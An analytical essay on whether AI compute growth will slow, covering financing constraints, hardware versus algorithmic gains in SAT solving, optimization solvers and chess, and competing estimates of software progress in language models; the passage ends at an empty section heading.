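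Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on growth, using Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion. About $15 billion of that pays for building five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the company renting them stops paying.

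Another $34.5 billion goes to a separate company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, guarantees $30 billion of this, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%, so some investors were willing to take on Anthropic's credit risk directly in return for higher interest.

The Information takes the opposite view, calling capital the main bottleneck in its account of a panel with executives from three cloud companies. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030. It puts the total investment at nearly $7 trillion. Over five years, that averages nearly $1.4 trillion a year, only about 40% more than today's $1 trillion.

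The Anthropic deals show that lenders will lend heavily to a lab with fast-growing revenue and the backing of rich suppliers. They are weaker evidence about what happens if that revenue disappoints. If demand fell so far that Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom's sales and the resale value of the chips would fall too, so the guarantee and the collateral could both lose value just when lenders needed them. Finance may therefore seem unlimited for years and then quickly become scarce.

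### The case for slowing before 2030

Nesov argues that developers can't afford the present pace of growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. He tracks the largest training systems at two-year intervals. The last two rows of the table are his projections.

| Year | Training system | FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100s | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not given |
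| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | projected | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030 | projected | not given | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, computing power grows about 3.55-fold a year. He considers spending $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion out of reach without much more capable AI. Once budgets stop growing, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance improves, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at the slower rate the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050.

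He adds that the money would buy less, because developers are running out of text. He estimated that an efficiently designed 2028 model would need 1,400 trillion tokens of training data, while the largest datasets developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion. Repeating the data helps only up to a point. He also doubted that training models to reason would add many new abilities. That doubt now seems less justified, because Epoch AI's index of benchmark results has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

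His hardware forecast has held up so far. Colossus 2 is somewhat more powerful than the system he expected for 2026. But his system for 2028 would need the power of about 15 million H100s, four times what Meta plans for Hyperion at the start of that year. Nesov anticipated this, writing in the comments that a two-gigawatt site in 2028 was more likely than the five-gigawatt site the trend required.

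In the same discussion he softened the long-run forecast. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI budgets grew similarly, by about 10% a year on average, the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. He expected a crash in the early 2030s and then a recovery. He thought this scenario was too plausible to rule out, but not especially likely.

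In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues mainly from what extra computation achieves. In the best-known measurements, a language model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so halving the error takes twenty doublings of compute, or about a millionfold increase. Steady progress therefore needs exponentially growing budgets.

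Ord expected only a little slowing in 2026, because developers could still increase the compute for reasoning training about tenfold before it matched the amount they used for initial training. They could perhaps increase it tenfold again after that. Beyond that point, he thinks scaling will contribute about half as much to progress as it has since 2020. He acknowledges that a new way to use computation could take over when the present ones stop producing gains, as happened repeatedly with Moore's law.

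### Could revenue keep it going?

OpenAI answers both arguments in a blog post describing a cycle in which more compute produces better models, which attract more customers, whose payments buy more compute. Its charts show compute and revenue both tripling every year. Ord finds the match suspiciously good. He thinks revenue probably determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, and doubts that ten times the compute would have brought in ten times the revenue.

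Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits Ord's explanation, since its revenue rose fivefold in five months while it had trouble keeping up with demand on its servers. But it also supports OpenAI's argument that customers can pay for growth. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute, less than its annualized revenue in May.

How far spending can grow depends on the size of the market for AI. Nesov estimates, judging by today's technology giants, that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns about $100 billion a year. If AI could do a large part of the world's paid work, the market would be worth tens of trillions. Even if AI companies could then spend $10 trillion a year on chips and data centres, ten times today's investment, spending would reach that level in less than two years at the present growth rate of 3.5-fold a year.

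Another reply is that a larger market pays for more chip research. One of Nesov's readers expected unusually large gains in performance per dollar before 2030, from this research and from competition that reduces Nvidia's profit margins. Nesov answered that removing those margins would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, a one-time gain equal to less than three years of progress at 1.4-fold a year. Research takes longer to have an effect, so today's spending could still be improving chips well into the 2030s.

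But if chip sales stop growing, so will the research budgets that depend on them. Another reader argued that chip improvement would then fall almost to zero, but figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that it would slow only gradually if the number of researchers stayed constant. Nesov's rate of 1.4-fold a year comes from a period when research budgets were growing, so it is not a safe minimum.

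Algorithm research would slow too, since researchers need chips for their experiments, and it would slow more if the best algorithms outperform others only in large runs. The effect would be delayed because, even with flat budgets, developers would add to their stock of chips for several years and could use their existing chips more efficiently. One reader guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding both chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its previous rate. By the same reasoning, if the growth of compute slowed sharply by 2029, AI progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

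## Hardware against algorithms in problems with long records

If spending on chips levels off, machine learning will depend more on better algorithms, so it matters how much algorithms can do without faster machines. Researchers can test this directly in a few older fields because the programs and computers from around 2000 still work. They can run the old programs on new machines and the new programs on old ones.

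### The satisfiability experiment

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every rule in a list. For example, if the rules are "*a* or *b*", "not *a*, or *c*", and "not *b*, or not *c*", making *a* and *c* true and *b* false satisfies all three. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to look for errors in chip designs and software, where the lists can have many thousands of variables. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a solver can't try them all. If it did, a computer twenty times as fast could handle only about four more variables in the same time.

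In the early 1990s the main solvers set one variable, worked out what followed from it, and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s programmers added clause learning, in which the solver works out which choices caused a contradiction and adds a rule against that combination, so it never tries it again elsewhere in the search.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old and three new solvers on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a 3 GHz Intel Xeon from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. They had to choose the problems carefully, because a modern solver finishes most of the early test problems in under a second and many recent ones are too big for the old machine. The table shows how many problems each solver finished.

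| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of old solvers** | **52.7** | **80** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of new solvers** | **93.7** | **191** |

The new machine alone raised the average by 27 problems, and the new algorithms alone raised it by 41. Together they raised it by 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains.

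Half of the increase came only from combining the new machine with the new solvers, so the credit each gets depends on which change is counted first. The new machine solves 27 more problems with the old solvers and 97 more with the new ones, an average of 62. The new solvers solve 41 more problems on the old machine and 111 more on the new one, an average of 76. Using these averages, hardware gets 45% of the credit and algorithms get 55%.

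Hardware and algorithms may have reinforced each other. MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race but was the weakest of the new solvers on the old machine, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it was tuned for modern hardware. Fast machines may also help people find better algorithms. In his blog post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but that most are hard to explore until computers are fast enough.

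But a count of solved problems can show this pattern even if the two gains are independent. Suppose 100 problems would each take an old solver 50 hours on an old machine. A machine twenty times as fast would need two and a half hours for each, so it would solve none within 900 seconds. An algorithm twenty times as fast, run on the old machine, would also solve none. Using both would take 450 seconds per problem and solve all 100.

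For the same reason, these counts don't measure speed-ups. A problem adds one to the count if its time drops from 901 seconds to 899, but nothing if it drops from 800 seconds to one. The count for the new solvers on the new machine was also close to the maximum of 200, so it could hardly have shown further improvement.

The algorithms' narrow win disappears if we count the problems that at least one of the three solvers finished. Old solvers on the new machine and new solvers on the old machine then both score 124. Old solvers on the old machine score 87, and new solvers on the new machine score 198.

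Some rules held back the new machine, since each solver ran without parallel processing and could use only a small part of the memory. The choice of old solvers favoured hardware, because Grasp already had clause learning. Several solvers from before clause learning was widely adopted finished fewer than 20 problems even on the 2019 machine. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers with and without clause learning in a uniform style. On the 2019 machine, his solver without it solved 4 problems, or 45 if another program simplified them first. His solver with clause learning solved 98 without that help. If the experiment had started with algorithms from a few years earlier, software would probably have won easily.

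### Linear and mixed-integer programming

Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, when costs and limits are all proportional to the quantities chosen. A refinery might use it to decide how much of each fuel to make. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route. These problems are much harder. If the best plan without the whole-number requirement uses 3.5 aircraft, the solver has to explore one branch with at most three and another with at least four, and each may branch again. Solvers reduce this work with "cutting planes", extra limits that exclude fractional answers without excluding any whole-number ones.

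Hernandez and Brown cite a test of commercial solvers released over 21 years, run on 1,892 mixed-integer problems with the hardware held fixed. Speed doubled every 13 months, for a total gain of nearly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law over the same period. Hernandez and Brown knew of no faster algorithmic progress in any related field. The chief executive of Gurobi, which sells one of the solvers, made the measurements.

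*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, repeats a similar figure for software, a 780,000-fold speed-up between 1991 and 2015. It multiplies this by 570,000 for hardware to get a total of about 450 billion. The hardware figure can't describe a single processor, because even at the record pace of 52% a year, processor speed would have risen only about 10,000-fold in the 22 years the figure covers.

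A more careful comparison gives much smaller numbers. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran the best commercial solvers from the start and end of that period on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. Algorithms had become about 9 times as fast for linear programs and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programs. To measure hardware, they ran an old program on both a Pentium III and the modern machine, which was about 20 times as fast. The total gain was therefore about 180-fold for linear programs and 1,000-fold for mixed-integer programs. The new solvers could use up to eight cores, so some of the gain credited to algorithms came from hardware.

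The 50-fold figure covers only problems that both generations could solve. The old solvers could not finish 149 of the 240 problems in a standard collection within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149. Koch and colleagues do not convert this into a speed-up, because the result would depend on the time limit. The measured speed-up on the whole collection is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. If each failure counts as 100 times the 24-hour limit, it becomes 8,125-fold. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, puts the combined gain from hardware and algorithms since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. Different ways of treating unsolved problems probably explain much of that range.

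Better algorithms matter most for problems that can't yet be solved. Koch and colleagues found that the first solution of a mixed-integer problem nearly always comes from a better algorithm. After that, hardware and algorithms both speed up solving, until the problem is easy and only hardware helps. One problem took 32 hours with the old solver on the old machine and less than three seconds with the new solver on the new machine, with the number of branches falling from 28,354 to one.

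Progress in these algorithms seems to have slowed. Koch and colleagues cite two earlier studies of CPLEX, a leading commercial solver. CPLEX became about 12 times as fast between its 1997 and 2002 versions, or 64% a year, but only 4.7 times as fast between 2002 and 2012, or 17% a year. The studies used different problems, and the second understates the gain because the 2002 version ran out of time on a quarter of its problems. Still, the slowdown came at about the time processors stopped getting faster quickly, which fits Hanson's suggestion.

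It also fits a simpler explanation. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), a new version of one solver ran almost ten times as fast as the previous one because its programmers finally used a backlog of existing theory about cutting planes. That jump probably came in the late 1990s, and a backlog can produce such a gain only once. Koch and colleagues report that each new idea now helps fewer problems, although every release still brings significant improvements.

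In mixed-integer programming, new hardware and new algorithms also complement each other less than they used to. New processors mainly offer more cores, which let a solver explore more branches at once, but better algorithms leave fewer branches to explore. Of 339 problems, the old solvers solved two without branching, and the new ones solved 25.

GPUs were a poor fit too, because the tables of numbers in these problems consist mostly of zeros. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used GPUs, but researchers have since developed linear programming algorithms that suit them. One of these algorithms, *cuPDLPx* (2025), is about three to seven times as fast as its predecessor on one standard benchmark.

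### Computer chess

Elo ratings predict the results of games between chess players or programs, and a 200-point advantage gives an expected score of about 76%. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) tested Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 1994 PC, and Stockfish is rated about 3,630 on a 2020 PC. When both ran on a modern machine, Rebel lost 1,893 of 1,911 games and drew the other 18, which put it 941 points behind. About 200 times as much computation had therefore raised Rebel's rating by 274 points. Hardware closed 23% of the original gap, and Hippke credits algorithms with the other 77%.

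Rating points make hardware look less important than it was, because each further increase in computation adds fewer points to an old program. Hippke estimates that hardware contributed about 50% of the gain over ten years. Measuring both gains as multiples of computation avoids this problem. On the same computer, Rebel needs about 800 times as long per move as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Better algorithms were therefore worth a factor of 800 and better hardware a factor of 200, so hardware accounts for 44% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

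Modern chess software can play well on old hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that Stockfish 8, rated about 3,400 on modern hardware, would reach about 3,000 on a 1997 PC. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish could match the supercomputer that beat Kasparov in 1997 while running on an ordinary 486 processor, a type already on sale in 1994. Ordinary PCs could therefore have run a world-champion program before anyone knew how to write one. This doesn't mean that somebody could have written it in 1994, because programmers today can test their ideas on far faster machines.

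Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute much more of the improvement to hardware. They compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power each one used, which explained 88% of the variation. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. At that rate, Rebel should have gained about 560 points from its faster machine, twice its actual gain. Algorithms and hardware both improved over those six decades, so gains that came from better programs can easily be attributed to computing power in a statistical comparison. Swapping the machines is a better test of cause, although Hippke's result covers only one old program.

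The table summarizes the comparisons. The shares for programming and chess use logarithms, and the share for SAT uses the average number of extra problems solved.

| Field | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 1999–2019 | 62 problems | 76 problems | 45% |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 20 times | 9 times | 58% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2001–2020 | 20 times | 50 times | 43% |
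| Chess | 1994–2020 | 200 times | 800 times | 44% |

The even split is between better algorithms and better chips, and doesn't count gains from using more chips. None of these tests ran the new programs in a data centre, but buying more chips has supplied most of the growth in training compute for machine learning.

### How typical these fields are

Most algorithms have improved much less than these. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each giving exact solutions to one kind of problem. It counted an improvement only if the worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. If one method needs *n*² steps for *n* items and another needs *n*, the second is a thousand times as fast for a thousand items and a million times as fast for a million.

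About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. The results also depend on problem size.

| Number of items | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Over twenty years, the median rates compound to about 3-fold, 16-fold and 140-fold. This favours fields with large datasets, such as machine learning.

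Progress was irregular, which yearly averages don't show. One problem in the survey, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, took about *n*³ steps in 1977 and only *n* by 1982. For a million items, that is a trillionfold improvement in five years. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because any method has to read the whole list. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that about half of the problems in a similar collection have already reached their theoretical limit.

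Approximate answers can avoid such limits, but only for some problems. Li and colleagues surveyed 118 problems and found that approximation had made about a fifth of them significantly faster in theory. For particular sizes and error limits, they calculated no noticeable speed-up in 85% to 90% of the problems. The gains in the remaining problems can be large. Finding the shortest route through 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, but an approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes, with a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

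Both surveys leave out much of the progress that matters in practice. Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential method to another as no improvement. By that rule, twenty years of work on SAT solvers would count as no improvement, because every known method still takes exponential time in the worst case. Li and colleagues suggest that approximations learned by neural networks may often lack guarantees, since so few traditional problems have good approximate algorithms. The lack of guarantees is a reason to doubt the reliability of these approximations, but a weak reason to expect slow progress, because a method can work well on most real problems without a guarantee.

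The fields with long records are also a biased sample. People keep running competitions and collecting test problems while results are still improving, but not once a problem has a perfect solution. Commercial solvers have paying customers, and their programmers tune them on the same public problems that researchers later use to measure progress. In a 2013 survey of chess, Go, SAT and other fields, Grace estimated that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. She warned that this was probably optimistic, because fields with fast progress attract attention and are easier to measure.

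Like the other favoured fields, machine learning has money, many researchers and public benchmarks, and the efficiency of image and language models has risen quickly. The solvers are therefore a better guide to machine learning than the median textbook algorithm. But people chose these fields for study after they had improved, so we can't use their records to estimate how often a field that is improving quickly today will keep improving that fast for another twenty years.

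## Hardware against software in neural networks

Nobody can afford to retrain the largest language models with the methods of ten years ago, whereas rerunning a SAT solver from 1999 takes a few minutes. Estimates of software progress in neural networks therefore rely on small experiments and on statistics about models that developers have already trained. Most of these estimates suggest that software improves much faster than chips. Newer experiments complicate that comparison, because much of the gain from better algorithms seems to appear only in large training runs.

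### How researchers estimate software progress

The simplest way to measure software efficiency is to track the least training compute needed to reach a fixed score. If that compute falls from 10²² FLOP to 10²⁰ in two years, efficiency has grown 100-fold, or tenfold a year. This method requires few assumptions, but developers often keep their training compute secret, and few models have nearly the same score. A single odd pair of models can also produce an absurd result. In an example from Epoch AI's newsletter essay, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would grow about 240 million-fold in a year.

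The alternative is to fit an equation to the scores, training compute and release dates of many models. Researchers use it to estimate how much scores rise with compute, and they attribute any further rise over time to software progress. This makes better use of scarce data, but the result depends on the form of the equation. The two causes are also hard to separate because developers increased compute and improved their methods in the same years.

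### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of published image-recognition networks and counted the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation, so software efficiency had doubled every 16 months for seven years. Moore's law would have made computation 11 times cheaper over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 61% of the combined gain and better chips for 39%.

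The most efficient network in 2019 needed half as much computation as AlexNet for each pass through the training images, and 22 times fewer passes. Most of the gain therefore came from learning from fewer passes.

Small choices changed the result considerably. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also reduced the size of the training steps more smoothly for the newer networks, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

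Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted an equation to image-recognition results. According to a summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they attributed 25% to 70% of the improvement to algorithms, 30% to 55% to compute and 10% to 30% to larger datasets. Compute here includes bigger budgets as well as better chips, so software's contribution was smaller relative to hardware as a whole than relative to Moore's law alone.

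### A 22,000-fold gain in language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applies the same approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a rule for how a model's error in predicting text depends on its size and its training data:

**prediction error = A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ data^β**

A, B, α and β are constants, and the error is the amount above an unavoidable minimum. To allow for software progress, the researchers multiplied the number of parameters and the amount of data each by a factor that grows exponentially with time. A model from 2023 then performs like a larger model from 2014 trained on more data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so multiplying the two factors gives the gain in software efficiency.

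In the preferred version of the equation, efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while the physical compute used in training runs grew about a millionfold. Effective compute therefore grew about 22 billion-fold, and physical compute accounted for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

Most of the millionfold growth in compute came from spending. If chips had improved at the pace of Moore's law, they would have become about 23 times better in nine years. That would account for 13% of the growth in effective compute, far less than software.

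The researchers also estimated how much each change contributed to the improvement in prediction error, averaging over the orders in which the changes could have happened, as in the SAT comparison. By this measure, larger models and datasets accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and better algorithms for 5% to 40%. For example, larger models and datasets accounted for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3.

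No pair of models in the data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a growth rate over nine years. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any time. If those with the most compute also have the best methods, the effects of compute and methods on scores can't be separated statistically. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and Epoch AI's essay reports that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The essay, written by someone who worked on the original estimate, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

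### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests whether known inventions can explain such a large gain. The team trained a small network of 3.6 million parameters using the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. In tests called ablations, they replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same prediction error.

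| Newer choice | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer, not after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each training step, instead of a simpler rule | 1.67 times |
| Rotary encoding, a way to mark the position of each word | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU, a different function inside each layer | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for reducing the step size | under 1.05 times |

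These savings partly overlap. The team compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a predicted gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The team compares its test to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which may run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. The test therefore exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed.

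The team did not test some important inventions in its ablations, so it took estimates for them from other research: about twofold for "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token, up to threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together with the measured 7.9, these give about 76-fold, which leaves a further 290-fold to explain.

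### Why larger runs gain more

The team's explanation is that some algorithms save more compute in larger runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that the LSTM's prediction error, above the unavoidable minimum, was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.067. For the Transformer the exponent was −0.093, so its error fell faster as compute grew.

When an LSTM needs ten times as much compute to reduce its error by some amount, a Transformer needs only 10^(0.067 ÷ 0.093), or about 5.25, times as much for the same reduction. Suppose a Transformer initially needs an eighth of the compute to match an LSTM. The table shows what happens as both get larger.

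| Compute used by the LSTM | Compute used by a Transformer with the same error | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 times |
| 80 | 5.25 | 15 times |
| 800 | 28 | 29 times |
| 8 million | 21,000 | 380 times |

Both algorithms stay the same throughout this table. But if developers moved down one row every year or two, a researcher who compared their models with LSTMs would report rapid software progress. That reported progress would stop if the developers stopped buying more compute.

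In the real experiments, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a higher level of error and 29-fold at a lower one. The team estimates it was about 77-fold at the scale of leading models in 2017. The other changes to the Transformer since 2017 hardly affected how its error fell with compute, so their benefit stayed about the same at every scale.

The team identified one other improvement whose benefit depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each in this example, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Switching to the newer rule saves more compute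 as budgets grow.

Extending these trends to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives three factors:

**352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400**

The team's own total, before rounding, is a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. This is within a factor of seven of the 22,000-fold estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and Chinchilla account for 88% of the total. For someone training a small model with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years.

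### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest uncertainty comes from extrapolating from small experiments to much larger models. According to Epoch AI's essay, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team extended the trend across about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would change from 3,360 to 485 or 35,860. The essay seems to discuss an earlier version of the work, in which the total exceeded 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP.

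Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might improve faster with compute than the one tested. Several earlier studies found that changing a network's design hardly affected how its error fell with compute, although one study of speech recognition also found that Transformers scale better.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a much smaller gain from the Transformer, 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 46. But its equation barely allows the gain to change with scale. The new experiments are better evidence that scale matters than of how much it matters for the largest models. They also measure only how well a model predicts text, and leave out reinforcement learning and everything else developers do after initial training ("pretraining").

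### What recent models suggest

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score and relates it to compute:

**capability = k × log(compute) + b**

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share the same methods. On average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Better software therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

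The estimates vary widely among the three families, however. The saving is fourfold a year using only the Llama 2 models and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year. The central estimate rises from sixfold to ninefold if the researchers instead track the developers with the most efficient software. All these figures depend on the assumption that the saving is the same at every scale.

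Epoch AI's essay lists two other recent estimates of software progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found a threefold gain a year. Aaron Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the compute needed to reach fixed scores and found a median reduction of 16-fold a year. His overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. Scher's method is the most sensitive to the choice of models, because each trend may depend on only a few of them.

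The essay gives a guess of tenfold a year, including gains from training after pretraining, but one of its comparisons suggests less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier but scored much higher on a test of general knowledge. Based on how scores on that test rise with compute, the essay estimates a gain of two to five times a year.

A tenfold yearly gain also seems too large for known changes in algorithms to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times as efficient. Yet the two have broadly similar designs. Either the gain was smaller, or much of it came from something other than design.

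### Better data or better algorithms

Better training data is the most likely explanation for most software progress in neural networks, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages, but they now select pages carefully, pay experts to write examples and use models to generate more. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025.

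Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer data and newer training recipes. They took one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of these using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

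Patel and Han say that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the gains don't multiply when measured in compute. Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. As in the ablations, separate tests overstated the combined gain by about a factor of three.

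Clean data may matter less for large models, because they have more capacity to spare for poor text and need so much text that a strict filter would leave too little. Filtering can also improve the data only so far, since most of the datasets are selections from the same collection of web pages. Small tests understate the value of better training recipes. Many of these changes prevent failures that happen only in large runs, so they save no compute in small ones.

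These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that the Transformer and Chinchilla supplied most of the gain, because the two experiments measured different things. Patel and Han measured progress from 2019, when the Transformer was already in use, and they tested knowledge and reasoning, which educational text improves. The earlier work began with LSTMs and tested how well a model predicts ordinary web text. A dataset that makes a model better at science questions may hardly improve its predictions of the next word on a typical web page.

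Steven Byrnes reaches a similar view from published results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, have probably raised efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. He allows threefold for mixture of experts, at most 1.5-fold for five smaller changes, and twofold for tricks that the ablations missed.

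Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would be about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects that the estimate counts some hardware gains twice. For example, a developer might use 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buy more chips and drop to 40% because of communication delays between them. If engineers rewrite the software and get back to 60%, training becomes 1.5 times as fast, and Amodei might call that algorithmic progress. But anyone who estimates training compute from the number of chips, assuming the usual 60%, has already counted that gain as hardware progress.

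Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more about training language models than he does, and Amodei can also see unpublished methods. But double counting is still a risk, especially for the engineering work that makes new chips usable.

The table compares the yearly estimates.

| Source | Gain per year | Range | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5–64 times, with updated data | Assumes equal software at all developers |
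| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | 1.8–2.6 times, if the gap in powers changes by 25% | Extends very small runs; ends in 2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 1–50 times | Depends on three Llama families |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 times | 2–40 times | Little data on training after pretraining |
| Scher | 20 times | 2–200 times | Few models at each score |
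| Epoch AI's newsletter essay | 10 times | 2–50 times | One author's judgement |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | 1.49–1.65 times | Small models; public recipes and data only |

The experiments give lower estimates of software progress than the statistics. The experiments leave out reinforcement learning, secret methods and data from experts, so their results should be too low. The statistics include, as general software progress, gains that depend on growing compute and benchmark scores that developers have trained for. A gain of several times a year is plausible for the largest developers, but it reflects both their software and their scale.

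### From $43,000 to $73

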